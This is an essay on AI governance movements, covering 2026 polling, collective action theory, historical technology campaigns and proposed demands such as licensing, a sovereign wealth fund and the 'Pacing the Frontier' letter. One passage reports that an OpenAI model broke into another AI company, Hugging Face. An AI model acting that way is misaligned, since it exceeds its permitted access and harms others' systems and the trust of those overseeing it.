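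Polls from one firm show how large this effect can be. In mid-February 2026, RMG Research asked 2,000 registered voters to name the most important political issue in a few words. Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 2,000 Registered Voters* (2026) puts the economy at 29% and climate at 1%. AI did not have its own category, so anyone who mentioned it was probably counted in the 6% marked "other". A week later, the firm listed issues one by one and asked how important each would be to people's votes. The economy was "very important" to 80%, according to Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2026). For climate change, the figure has been at least 34% in every wave the firm lists, so the gap between that and 1% comes from how the question was asked.

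The same caution applies to exit polls. According to CBS News (2026), about nine in ten voters called government corruption a major factor in their vote, and about as many said so of the cost of living, compared with 56% for data centres. When voters had to choose their most important issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second. CBS also found that most self-identified Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted predominantly for Republican candidates, so other things decided their vote.

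The August survey found that opponents of data centres preferred Democratic House candidates to Republicans by 48% to 25%, and the link remained after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. This is better evidence that the issue influenced votes, but it isn't proof, because some people who already planned to vote Democratic may have adopted their candidate's view of data centres during the campaign.

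A low ranking doesn't rule out a constituency, however. In Puck's survey, only 1% of voters chose gun rights as the biggest issue and 1% chose abortion, yet members of Congress recognise that both have constituencies. On each issue, a minority of voters choose candidates by their position, and established organisations tell those voters how each candidate has acted. If 2% of voters switched from one candidate to the other over AI, they would change the margin by four points, which is enough to decide a close race. So far, the 2% who put AI first don't vote together in this way. Puck didn't ask what policies they wanted, so some of them may even want less regulation.

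Politicians' beliefs about voters matter here as much as voters' actual views. In April 2026 the Washington news outlet Punchbowl News asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterms. Only 6% named AI or data centres, while 93% named the cost of living (*The Canvass Capitol Hill*, 2026). Democratic and Republican staff hardly differed.

The elections may have changed that judgement. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser now at the progressive group Groundwork Collective, told Bloomberg afterwards that members would be "much more frightened" of being on the wrong side of voters than of pro-AI spending. He was speaking as an advocate, and fear after an election can fade. But merely suspecting that a colleague lost his seat over AI may be enough to make a legislator cautious.

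### Why a majority may stay unorganised

People who care a lot about a rule may still do nothing to get it adopted. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When everyone gets a benefit whether or not they helped win it, each person is better off leaving the work to others. Small groups whose members each have a lot at stake have less of this problem than large groups whose members each have a little.

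Suppose a new rule would cost five AI firms $2 billion each and be worth $100 to each of 250 million adults. The firms would lose $10 billion and the public would gain $25 billion, so the country would be $15 billion better off. A firm that could cut the rule's chance of passing by ten percentage points would save $200 million on average, so it would be willing to spend $50 million on the attempt even if the other four firms contributed nothing.

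An adult who gives up an evening to support the rule stands to gain $100 if it passes. If her effort raises the chance of that by one in a million, which is a generous estimate, her expected gain from the effort is a hundredth of a cent. She will get the $100 even if the rule passes without her help. Everyone else can reason the same way, so a rule worth $25 billion to the public may have nobody working for it.

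Actual political spending is at least consistent with this. Leading the Future, the super PAC network that wants light regulation, spent at least $54 million on the midterms, about half of one per cent of what the imaginary firms would lose. Its side also has the easier task, because a federal law needs both chambers of Congress and usually 60 votes in the Senate, which gives an organised opponent several chances to stop or dilute it.

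Research on American policy gives Olson some support. In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) compared government policy on almost 1,800 questions with the preferences of different groups. They found that average citizens' preferences had almost no independent effect on policy, while organised interests had a substantial one. Their findings are consistent with the lack of a federal law on AI despite high poll numbers for regulation.

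But Olson's argument can't be a complete account of how people behave, because it implies that nobody should bother to vote, and many millions do. People who are already at the polling station can also take AI into account without losing any extra time. Finding out what each candidate has done about AI and telling enough voters in time is expensive, and somebody has to pay for it.

### Ways round the problem

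An existing organisation such as a union or a church already has staff, meeting places, a list of addresses and members who joined for other reasons. Adding AI to its work takes much less money and effort than building a group from nothing. But AI has to compete with everything else the organisation does, and leaders will favour the parts of the issue that affect their own members. A teachers' union, for example, has good reason to care about AI in classrooms but less reason to spend its dues on the testing of frontier models.

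Olson's solution was selective benefits, which go only to people who join. A union might offer legal help to members whose employers replace them with software, and a professional association might offer training or insurance. Groups concerned with existential risk are badly placed to use this method because preventing a catastrophe would benefit everyone, including people who never joined.

A sponsor with a large enough stake or strong enough conviction can pay for a whole campaign. Public First, with money from Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei and other supporters of AI safety, put more than $63 million into the midterms. That is more than Leading the Future's own minimum figure, so the pro-regulation side did not have the shortage of money that Olson's example would predict. But it depended on a few rich people, who can change their minds. On the other side, Greg Brockman backed out of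 a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future after OpenAI employees objected, and the investor Ron Conway said he would not give again. Sponsors can also buy advertisements much more easily than they can recruit members who will still be active the next year.

Moral commitment, by contrast, changes the calculation itself. If the woman in the example cared about everyone else's $100 as much as her own, her one-in-a-million contribution would be worth $25,000, enough to justify the evening. Few people are that impartial, but with 250 million others affected, even slight concern for each of them would outweigh her own stake. This helps to explain why people who fear extinction began organising while the much larger number with milder worries did not. It also means that a movement's first members will tend to be its most alarmed supporters, who are less likely than the average poll respondent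 to settle for rules rather than a halt.

Opponents of a local data centre face a much easier version of Olson's collective action problem. There may be only a few thousand of them, each with a lot at stake over noise, water or electricity bills, and they can put their case to a council that meets nearby.

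## Have earlier movements governed a technology without stopping it?

Some broad campaigns for public rules have won rules that lasted, although Olson's reasoning implies that such campaigns should rarely get going. British mill workers, American car-safety campaigners and people with AIDS all changed how an industry worked without shutting it down. The nuclear freeze campaign asked for a halt to new weapons and may instead have helped bring about a treaty. Critics of nuclear power often began by asking for safer reactors, and several countries ended up with no reactors.

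### Machine breakers and the ten-hour day

The Luddites were English textile workers who destroyed machinery between 1811 and 1816. Many of them operated machines for a living, and they chose which ones to break, though their name now means an enemy of technology. In Nottinghamshire they broke the "wide" knitting frames that employers used to make cheap, inferior goods. Yorkshire's croppers, who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth, attacked the shearing frames that were taking their work. The historian Malcolm Thomis wrote in *The Luddites* (1970) that the attacks "did not imply any necessary hostility to machinery as such". Eric Hobsbawm called them "collective bargaining by riot". Workers scattered across many small workshops could hardly strike together, but by breaking machines they could make it expensive for an employer to ignore them.

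The Luddites wanted employers to respect customary pay and standards of work. Letters from the Midlands appealed to the Company of Framework Knitters, a recognised body that already negotiated with employers, while letters from the North West asked the government for higher minimum wages and an end to child labour. The knitters also tried lawful means. In 1812 their committee got a bill to regulate the trade through the House of Commons, but the Lords rejected it.

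The government sent about 12,000 troops and made frame-breaking punishable by death. In January 1813 it put more than 60 men on trial at York, some of whom had nothing to do with the movement. Thirty went free, but the hangings and transportations broke the campaign.

Twenty years later, workers in the same northern districts campaigned for shorter hours, which mill owners could grant without giving up any machines. The Ten Hour Movement wanted a ten-hour working day for everyone under 18, and many adult millhands hoped this would force the mills to stop for them too. Parliament had been passing factory laws since 1802 with little effect. Its 1819 Act had led to only two prosecutions by 1825, partly because magistrates could not inspect a mill until two witnesses had sworn that the owner was breaking the law.

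In 1830 Richard Oastler, a Tory, wrote to the *Leeds Mercury* that Bradford's mill children were worse off than plantation slaves. Workers formed "Short Time Committees" across Yorkshire and Lancashire to campaign for shorter factory hours. The movement brought together people who agreed on little else. According to The Peel Web, they included Socialists, Ultra Tories and Chartists (campaigners for working men's right to vote).

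Experts helped the movement in ways it did not always welcome. In 1832 its ally in Parliament, Michael Sadler, chaired a committee that heard millworkers and doctors describe exhaustion and beatings. Newspapers printed extracts and the public was appalled, but MPs objected that Sadler had chosen all the witnesses and none had testified on oath. The government appointed its own commission, which the movement tried to boycott. The commissioners found beatings much rarer than Sadler had claimed, but they agreed with the movement's main point, that long hours did children permanent physical harm and Parliament should intervene.

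The resulting Factory Act of 1833, as UK Parliament summarises it, barred children under nine from factories and limited work to eight hours a day up to the age of 13 and twelve hours up to 18. The movement disliked the Act because owners could work children in two shifts and keep adults working for 15 hours. But the Act also created four factory inspectors. They could not watch all 4,000 mills, but they reported that magistrates reduced fines so far that it paid to break the law. Lord Ashley, who had taken over from Sadler, read their findings to the government in the Commons.

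In 1844 Parliament extended the twelve-hour limit to women and made owners fence dangerous machinery. A ten-hour bill failed by ten votes in 1846, according to the inspector R. W. Cooke-Taylor, quoted in Spartacus Educational's *1847 Factory Act*. It passed a year later, 17 years after Oastler's letter. UK Parliament notes that the 1847 Act needed further legislation to work. The ruin that mill owners had predicted never came, and from the 1860s Parliament extended the factory laws to other industries.

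Some mill owners had commercial reasons to accept limits. In 1831 the MP John Hobhouse told the Commons that leading manufacturers wanted a law against night work because they could not compete with small mills that ran all night. The economist Howard Marvel argued in 1977 that the 1833 Act favoured large steam-powered mills over water-powered rivals, which needed to run long hours when the river was high. If he is right, the workers' victory was partly a victory of big firms over small ones. A leading AI company that asks for regulation may likewise stand to gain over smaller rivals.

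### Car safety after 1965

For decades, American carmakers blamed road deaths on bad drivers. Meanwhile, doctors and engineers studied what killed people inside a crashing car and learned that seat belts, padded dashboards and collapsible steering columns could save many of them. But they had no way to make carmakers install these features.

Ralph Nader, a young lawyer who wanted federal standards for car design, published *Unsafe at Any Speed* in November 1965. His only allies were a few senators, their staff and some journalists, and he had no mass organisation. General Motors then hired private detectives to follow him, and in March 1966 its president had to apologise at a Senate hearing. By September Congress had passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act with no votes against it. William Haddon, a doctor who had studied crashes much the way others study epidemics, became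 the first head of the new safety agency.

This is poor evidence that winning rules takes a mass movement, because experts already had the remedy and a scandal created the pressure to adopt it. Defending the rules took far longer than winning them. In 1974 Congress stopped the agency from requiring a device that kept a car from starting until the driver buckled up, because drivers hated it. The Reagan administration cancelled a rule on automatic belts and airbags in 1981, and insurers had to go to the Supreme Court to get the issue reconsidered. Airbags became compulsory in all new cars only in the late 1990s.

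Deaths per 100 million miles driven fell from 5.5 in 1966 to about 1.1 in 2019. Better roads, better emergency medicine and less drunk driving account for some of the decline. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers in safer cars took more risks, which cancelled out the benefit, but later research has mostly found a much smaller offset.

### Patients who learned the science

A group of New Yorkers founded ACT UP in March 1987, when AIDS killed nearly everyone who developed it and regulators were just approving the first drug against it, AZT. ACT UP's members wanted faster access to experimental drugs and changes to drug trials, which often excluded women and drug users and forbade participants to take other medicines they needed.

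The sociologist Steven Epstein explains in *Impure Science* (1996) how AIDS activists without scientific training gained a say in how drug trials were run. They learned enough virology and statistics that researchers could no longer dismiss them. They could also claim to speak for patients, whose cooperation every trial needed. They combined ethical and scientific arguments. Treating patients better would produce better data, they argued, because desperate patients shared pills or secretly took other drugs, which spoiled the results. Some statisticians already favoured trials under realistic conditions, and the activists sided with them.

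AIDS activists kept protesting in the streets while they did this reading. In October 1988 more than a thousand people demonstrated at the headquarters of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The following year Anthony Fauci, who led federal AIDS research, endorsed a plan to give experimental drugs to patients who could not join a trial. Activists won seats on the committees that planned federal trials, and in 1992 the FDA adopted a formal route for accelerated approval.

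Some of the activists then changed their minds. In 1993 a large trial found no lasting benefit from taking AZT early. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group, which had split from ACT UP, infuriated other activists by urging the FDA to demand a bigger trial of a new drug, saquinavir, before approving it.

The AIDS campaign suggests that, despite Leicht's doubts, a small, well-read group inside a movement can sometimes revise its technical demands quickly. But that group had grown distant from many of the patients it spoke for, and Epstein describes how activists who gained expertise became a kind of elite themselves.

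### The nuclear freeze

Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, proposed in 1980 that the United States and the Soviet Union should both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with verification. This conditional halt resembles the promise that protesters now ask of AI companies. The proposal was simple enough to put to a vote, and many church groups and town meetings voted on it.

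The nuclear freeze campaign grew fast. In June 1982 perhaps a million people rallied in New York, and in November voters in eight of nine states approved a freeze in referendums. The House of Representatives passed a weakened resolution in May 1983, but the Senate refused to. In the 1984 presidential election, Walter Mondale, who supported a freeze, lost 49 states to Ronald Reagan, who opposed it. Polls had shown around 70% support for a freeze, but few people chose a president on that basis.

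The nuclear freeze never happened, but in 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles. The historian Lawrence Wittner, in *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003), credits the protests with pushing Reagan towards negotiation. Others credit Gorbachev, Reagan's own horror of nuclear war, or the American arms build-up that the campaign had opposed.

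The timing supports a modest version of Wittner's claim. Reagan opened talks on long-range weapons in June 1982, when the campaign was near its peak, and the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf found evidence in a 1998 study that public pressure helped bring the talks about. But by the time of the treaty, the campaign had faded and the Soviet Union had a leader who wanted a deal.

### Nuclear power, where safety became a stop

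In the early 1970s, the Union of Concerned Scientists and other American critics questioned whether a reactor's emergency cooling would work and asked for stricter standards. The Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for both setting the standards and promoting nuclear power, so its assurances did little to settle the matter. Congress split the agency in 1974.

In 1976, California's legislature compromised by barring new nuclear plants only until the federal government approved a permanent way to dispose of their most dangerous waste. But half a century later, the country still has no permanent disposal site for that waste, and California has never lifted the bar on new conventional plants.

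Other countries abandoned nuclear power. Austria finished a reactor at Zwentendorf and then voted in 1978, by 50.5%, not to switch it on. Italy closed its plants after a referendum in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster. In West Germany, farmers and winegrowers occupied a building site at Wyhl in 1975. Their cause became central to the new Green party, which entered government and agreed on a phase-out. A later government extended the reactors' lives but reversed that decision after the Fukushima accident of 2011. Germany shut its last three reactors in April 2023.

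Protest was not the only reason American utilities cancelled more than 100 nuclear reactors. They often did so because costs had soared and demand for electricity had grown more slowly than they expected. France built many reactors despite large demonstrations. In a 1986 comparison of four countries, the political scientist Herbert Kitschelt argued that French opponents had few ways to intervene, while American and German opponents could use courts, licensing hearings and local governments.

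Stopping nuclear power also caused deaths. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in a 2019 working paper that Germany's nuclear phase-out caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly from pollution by the coal plants that replaced its reactors.

### What the governing campaigns had in common

| Campaign | Demand | Organisation | Part played by experts | Main period | Result |
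|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luddites | Customary pay and standards | Secret local groups | Very little | 1811–1816 | Suppressed by troops and courts |
| Factory hours | Ten-hour day | Short Time Committees, allied MPs | Investigated harm, drafted rules, exposed evasion | 1830–1847 | Legal limits and inspectors |
| Car safety | Federal design standards | Nader, senators, journalists | Had worked out the remedies | 1965–1966 | Standards and an agency |
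| AIDS drug trials | Faster access, better trials | ACT UP and its offshoots | Activists became experts | 1987–1992 | New access rules, seats on committees |
| Nuclear freeze | Halt by both superpowers | Local groups, churches | Forsberg wrote the proposal | 1980–1984 | No freeze, disputed influence on arms control |
| Nuclear power | Safer reactors, later none | Local groups, Green parties | Scientists on both sides | 1970s–2023 | Stops in Austria, Italy and Germany |

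The people behind the three successful campaigns to govern a technology needed that technology. Mill workers lived on mill wages, the public Nader campaigned for drove to work, and patients wanted more drugs, so none of them would have gained from a halt. By contrast, a family living near a proposed reactor could get its electricity elsewhere. It would lose very little if the plant was cancelled, while a safer plant would still leave it with some risk.

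These campaigners could also tell when they had got what they asked for, because workers could check their hours against a clock and patients knew whether they could get the drug. But people never agreed on how safe a nuclear reactor had to be, and each accident abroad reopened the question at home. Because serious accidents were rare, a year without one was little evidence that reactors were safe.

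Finally, each campaign left behind people or an agency whose job was to continue its work: the factory inspectors, the car-safety agency, and the activists on the trial committees. Nuclear reactors also had regulators, but the American regulator began with a conflict of interest that its critics continued to hold against it.

Six campaigns are too few to prove that any of these features caused success, and historians write more about famous movements than about those that faded. Still, the difference in who needed the technology is hard to dismiss, and AI has both kinds of public. Many voters already use chatbots and so have some reason to want them made safe. The neighbours of a planned data centre are in much the same position as the neighbours of a planned reactor.

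### Does shared progress need organised pressure?

In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson build a general theory on cases like the factory movement. They argue that new technology does not automatically make most people better off. Wages rise when technology gives workers new and more valuable things to do and workers have enough power to claim a share of the gains. Employers left to themselves may prefer machines that replace and monitor people. Acemoglu and Johnson conclude that technology benefits most people only when "countervailing powers", such as unions, voters and reform movements, push it that way.

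Andrea Dehlendorf, who spent three decades organising low-paid workers, applies the argument to AI in *Will AI upend or reinforce the neoliberal order?* She quotes the book's claim that a more inclusive technology can emerge "only if the basis of social power changes". Her examples of such power are the Hollywood writers' strike and an American football players' contract that restricts how the league can use their biometric data.

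The best evidence for the theory comes from early industrial Britain. The economic historian Robert Allen calculated in 2009 that output per worker rose 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose only 12%. From 1840 to 1900, output per worker rose 90% and real wages rose 123%. These figures are consistent with workers organising and then getting their share of the gains.

Allen's own explanation doesn't require a movement. He argues that the new machines made capital scarce and profitable, and that wages caught up once investors had accumulated enough of it. The timing also doesn't fit Acemoglu and Johnson's explanation perfectly, because wages began to catch up when unions were still small and before most working men could vote. They can answer that the Chartists and the factory reformers applied pressure without the vote, and that railways created new kinds of work. Both explanations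 may be partly true, and the wage figures alone can't distinguish between them.

Economists also object that buyers gain from innovation without organising. William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations, and that most of the rest went to consumers. But a consumer may also be a worker, and cheaper shirts did little to compensate a handloom weaver who lost his trade.

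In a passage from *The Technology Trap* (2019) that jasmi.news quotes, the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey separates "enabling" technologies, such as the telescope, from "replacing" ones, such as the power loom. People resist the replacing kind because it threatens their incomes. Frey argues that rulers before the Industrial Revolution often blocked such machines for fear of unrest, and that the Luddites failed because the British state had come to side with the manufacturers. Many of the workers who lost out did not live to see the benefits. The trap is that letting such workers block machines may make their grandchildren poorer. Workers can now vote, so their resistance could succeed where the Luddites failed.

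Frey's account fits the Yorkshire croppers well but the Nottinghamshire knitters less well. The knitting frame was more than 200 years old by 1811, and the knitters objected to how employers used it. Income doesn't explain the winegrowers' protest at Wyhl either. Jasmine Sun concludes from Frey that AI needs a grand bargain to share out its gains, but a bargain over wages would do little for someone who opposes a data centre because of its effect on the water supply.

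Michael Toscano, a conservative campaigner, reaches a similar conclusion in an essay for Compact. He borrows the idea of the "double movement" from Karl Polanyi's *The Great Transformation* (1944), in which the spread of markets provokes a reaction to protect society, including factory laws. Polanyi observed that believers in free markets treated this reaction as a conspiracy, and Toscano thinks AI investors are making the same mistake about worried parents and state legislators. He wants families, churches and unions to negotiate with Silicon Valley inside the government. He cites the president of the Teamsters, who says his union's mission is to give workers a voice in new technology, not to stop it.

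### The lessons advocates draw

Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel (2025) of Social Change Lab, which researches protest movements, make the fullest attempt to apply this kind of history to AI in *AI is on the march. Is the AI safety movement ready?* They conclude that movements may be well suited to AI because it is fast-moving, unpredictable and wide-ranging, and that most advocacy has been too slow and too cut off from the public.

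In June 2025, the same organisation listed five ingredients of a successful movement in Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?*: shared grievances, a trigger event, leaders with a story to tell, resources and a political opening. It found that AI lacked most of them, and thought people were "more infatuated with AI than fearful of it". That view of public opinion looks out of date after the 2026 polls. A trigger event can also strengthen either calls to regulate a technology or calls to stop it. The General Motors scandal helped people who already had a set of standards to propose, while Chernobyl helped people who already wanted reactors closed. An AI disaster would probably strengthen whichever demand had better-organised supporters at the time.

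Social Change Lab also argues that a movement need not reject AI, just as climate activists oppose dirty energy and not energy itself. But those activists do want to end the burning of coal and oil, so if frontier training is AI's equivalent of dirty energy, a movement that followed their example would try to halt frontier training.

Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, told Transformer that he takes hope from British abolitionism. Slavery was deeply embedded in the economy and very expensive to end, and campaigners changed the public's mind quickly. They combined petitions with patient lobbying. But it took them from 1787 to 1807 to end the slave trade, and another three decades to free the enslaved. Their goal was also abolition, which makes them a better model for PauseAI than for a movement that wants to regulate AI. In 1788, Parliament limited the number of captives a ship could carry,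 and some abolitionists feared that regulation would make the trade respectable. People who regard frontier AI as intolerable could object to safety audits for the same reason.

Another precedent for stopping a technology is European resistance to genetically modified crops. *Go Mobilize*, an advocate's study of that resistance, credits protests with a de facto moratorium in the late 1990s and notes that small demonstrations drew heavy coverage. It also judges that the biotechnology lobby had outspent the AI lobby, but it predates the tens of millions of dollars that AI investors spent on an election.

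Those who prefer rules for AI to a halt tend to look to workers' movements for precedents. Snow (2026), in *We Can Do Better than Luddism*, admires the machine breakers' stand but points out that they lost, and recommends organising as 19th-century shipwrights did.

Advocates mention climate activism more than any other model, but they disagree about what to learn from it. In 2023 the writer Erik Hoel summed up its effective methods as "panic, lobbying, and outrage". Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab admires how groups with very different tactics could all work towards lower emissions, but doubts whether people worried about copyright, jobs and extinction could find a similar shared goal. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US notes that climate became a partisan issue in the United States, and wants AI to avoid that "at all costs".

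The most important recommendation in AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism* is to build alliances in both parties, though it cautions against relying too much on one movement's history. The ten-hour campaign supports the advice. In March 1844 MPs rejected a twelve-hour limit by three votes and a ten-hour limit by seven, because both parties had split. The government had to withdraw its bill and start again. It could not treat shorter factory hours as an opposition cause when so many of its own supporters had voted for them.

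### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Sadler could call an injured millworker to testify before a committee. AI has also harmed people, such as Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition system misidentified him. A campaign built on cases like his could win rules on policing but might never lead to rules on training frontier models. No one would survive extinction to testify about it, and a movement that waits for a smaller catastrophe to produce witnesses is taking a large risk. The debate over this risk resembles the one over nuclear power, in which people argued for decades about accidents that had mostly not happened.

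Earlier technologies also changed slowly enough for the law to catch up. An inspector appointed in 1833 would have recognised most of what he saw in a mill in 1847, and Parliament had time to correct its drafting mistakes. Frontier AI models change within months, so there may not be time for a campaign that long. AIDS activists kept up with a fast-moving science, but they could read much of it in medical journals, whereas AI companies keep much of their research secret.

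All but one of these campaigns made demands that a single country could meet by itself. Mill owners warned Parliament about foreign competition, but the children and the mills were both in Britain, where an inspector could reach them. American car standards apply to every car sold in the country, wherever it was built, and rules on AI products could work the same way. They would not protect anyone from a dangerous system built and run abroad. The exception was the nuclear freeze, whose central demand depended on a rival power. A million people marched for it in New York, but they had no vote over the Soviet government.

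## What could a movement to govern AI demand?

The Ten Hour Movement was named after its demand, a ten-hour working day. People who want to govern AI have no demand that short. Their proposals range from licences for companies that train frontier models to a yearly payment for every American.

### Rules for the companies

A licensing law would require companies to get permission before training certain models. *A Roadmap for Governing AI* (Allen, Hubbard and colleagues, 2024) proposed that an American regulator license laboratories working on models likely to have new capabilities. The regulator would set standards for testing during training and criteria for release, and independent auditors would check the developers' evaluations. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require disclosure, but neither gives officials the power to refuse a training run.

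The federal government has already held models back without a licensing law. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials found similar capabilities in it. A statute could replace these ad hoc decisions with criteria that companies and the public can read in advance.

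PauseAI (2025) wants developers to be legally liable for crimes that people commit with their systems. Regulators then don't have to predict which model will be dangerous, because a company that expects to pay for the damage has its own reason to look for dangers. But a company can't pay more than it owns. If a model caused $500 billion of damage and its developer was worth $50 billion, other people would bear nine-tenths of the loss, and the developer would have had no financial reason to prevent that part.

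### A say and a share

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to oversee AI companies by owning half of them. His June 2026 bill would put a one-time 50% tax, payable in stock, on companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales. According to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would use the shares to block decisions that hurt the public. Sanders said Americans must have "the ability to slow it down". If half the stock carried half the votes, the commission could block any ordinary resolution but would need another shareholder's help to pass its own.

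The fund would also pay a 5% annual dividend. On $7 trillion that comes to $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 per person. If the companies paid out less than 5%, the fund would have to sell shares to cover the difference, and the commission would lose votes with each sale.

The Associated Press reported that Donald Trump and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have also shown interest in a public stake, though Sanders goes much further. Politicians who agree on "sharing the gains" may still want very different policies, since the phrase can mean anything from a Christmas bonus to a large transfer of wealth, according to Savage Minds' *AI Populism Could Redeem the AI Transition* (2026).

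California Governor Gavin Newsom's version is "universal basic capital", in which public wealth funds give people investments in companies. He prefers this to a basic income. "We don't need charity. We need ownership," he said in May 2026, according to the employee-ownership group NCEO. Two days later he signed an order on AI and jobs. It requires state agencies to explore options including severance standards, worker ownership and universal basic capital (Governor of California, 2026), but doesn't create any of these programmes.

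Newsom also told the state to study how unions are negotiating over AI, according to Piedmont Exedra's *After AI layoffs, Newsom orders state government to find ways* (2026). Union bargaining comes closer to giving workers a say than stock does. An employee who owns a few shares may still get no warning before her employer introduces monitoring software, whereas a union contract can require the employer to give notice and bargain first.

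### The ability to slow down

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", shortly after news that an OpenAI model had broken into another AI company, Hugging Face. The blogger Zvi reproduced the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and counted 1,224 signers by the next day. Just under half of them worked at Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter.

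The signers note that AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. Progress could then move faster than people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, so society "may need the option to buy time". Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody yet has a way to slow them all down together. The signers therefore ask the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development.

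They ask for nothing else. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter contains no call for a stop or a pause. The letter also doesn't specify what the tools are, who would decide to use them or what would justify using them. The tools might include a way to check how many chips a rival is using for training and an agreed procedure for deciding when to slow down.

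This restraint allowed people who disagree to sign the same text. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thinks the world may soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while Vie McCoy, a colleague who signed, opposes stopping. Nate Soares of MIRI objects to the vagueness. He suspects readers will take "emerging risks" to mean incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, when many signers mean human extinction.

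In February 2025, PauseAI called on individual countries, above all the United States, to immediately pause training of the most powerful general AI systems. Under its proposal, a treaty would then set up an international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites, to approve large training runs and deployments. In February 2026, PauseAI supporters marched in London and asked the heads of AI companies to back a pause in principle. PauseAI (2026) says Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already done so.

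A government could do everything the letter's signers ask without limiting how fast companies train AI. But PauseAI's treaty would need the same tools they ask for, since neither the United States nor China would stop just because the other promised to. People who want a pause can therefore support the letter as a first step, alongside people who hope a pause is never needed but want the tools as a precaution.

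PauseAI's agency would also be a licensing authority, much like the one Allen and colleagues propose. Allen and colleagues would license developers that meet set standards, but PauseAI would allow training only if safety "can be guaranteed", and never if that proves impossible. Nobody can guarantee the safety of a frontier model today, so PauseAI's version would halt development.

### Leicht's case against fixed demands

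Leicht worries that a movement would get stuck on outdated demands, partly because the technology keeps changing. Which rules would help depends on how close Chinese models are to American ones, and on how much of a system's ability comes from its initial training, from later refinement or from the computing power it uses while answering.

A movement can't easily change its demands, since its members may resent a new one. Safety groups have so far asked mostly for modest measures, such as transparency rules or whistleblower protections, which he thinks are too dull to bring out a crowd.

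Nobody can count AI safety's successes the way road safety campaigners counted deaths, so a movement could mistake a harmful change for a win. If companies stopped releasing their most advanced models but kept using them internally, campaigners might celebrate while the danger grew where the public couldn't see it.

An advocate has to persuade a senator that the movement will reward a vote for a particular bill. If its members only want "AI regulation", the senator can give them something easier, such as labels on AI-generated pictures, and expect the same reward.

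Leicht's example of a movement tied to a single demand is the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union. He thinks its supporters could not have moved on to another cause, and cites the weakness of the UK Independence Party (UKIP) since the campaign. A reader replied that the same coalition had come together again under the same leader, around migration and the claim that elites had thwarted Brexit. The reader's argument is stronger, because although UKIP faded, Nigel Farage's newer party, Reform UK, won about 14% of the vote in the 2024 general election. But the reader added that goals that keep expanding rarely make good policy.

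PauseAI has also changed its demand and continued as a group. In October 2024 it wanted a pause on systems "more powerful than GPT-4" (PauseAI, 2024). Four months later it wanted a temporary pause on "the most powerful general AI systems". But its definition of those systems hardly changed. It kept the threshold of 10²⁵ operations that Leicht calls unworkable, and it replaced "expected to exceed GPT-4" with a score above 86%, about what GPT-4 itself scored, on a multiple-choice test called MMLU.

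John Sherman, who runs a YouTube channel on AI risk, objected on democratic grounds. He told Leicht that a small group in San Francisco has no right to decide who gets to discuss a threat to everyone's children, and that politicians will do nothing without mass pressure, which requires simple messages. Leicht answered that he welcomes public engagement and opposes only strategic efforts to build it. If the support is real, he said, nobody needs to build it. Olson's argument gives reason to doubt this, since even sincere support can stay unorganised until someone does the practical work of organising it.

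A movement could also accept that the rules must keep changing and demand a permanent institution with the power to revise them, leaving the technical details to its staff.

### A number or an authority?

Suppose a movement has to choose between two bills. One would put strict safety duties on any model trained with more than 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) computing operations. The other would create a permanent authority to decide which models need a licence and on what terms.

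Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for every token (a word or part of one) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters would use about 9 × 10²⁴ operations if trained on 15 trillion tokens, which falls just short of the first bill's threshold, but would be covered if trained on 17 trillion.

A volunteer going door to door could recite the threshold, but neither she nor an expert could explain why the second model is dangerous and the first isn't, because computation is only a rough proxy for danger. She could easily explain the licence, since most people know that a company needs approval to sell a new medicine. Simple wording also helps recruitment. Sloan (2026) writes in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* that he would not have joined a march against AI in general. He joined because he admired Stop the AI Race's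 demand for a conditional pause, which fits into one sentence.

Passing either bill would be a visible win, but outsiders couldn't then see how many operations a company was using unless it reported them or an inspector checked. A licensing authority could publish each licence and refusal, and campaigners could celebrate the refusals. If it approved every application, however, the public couldn't easily tell whether the models were safe or the officials were lax. The authority would have to license training and internal use as well as release, or it would encourage the hidden use that worries Leicht.

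Technical change would quickly make the threshold outdated. Suppose that each year developers need only a third of the computation they needed the year before to reach a given level of ability. After two years, a model that once took 10²⁵ operations would take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ and fall outside the law. Meanwhile, as computing got cheaper, the law would cover more models that nobody considers dangerous. The example threshold in PauseAI's proposal looks even more dated. An agency would have to approve training runs for models above a certain size, such as 1 billion parameters, but models of that size can now run on a phone.

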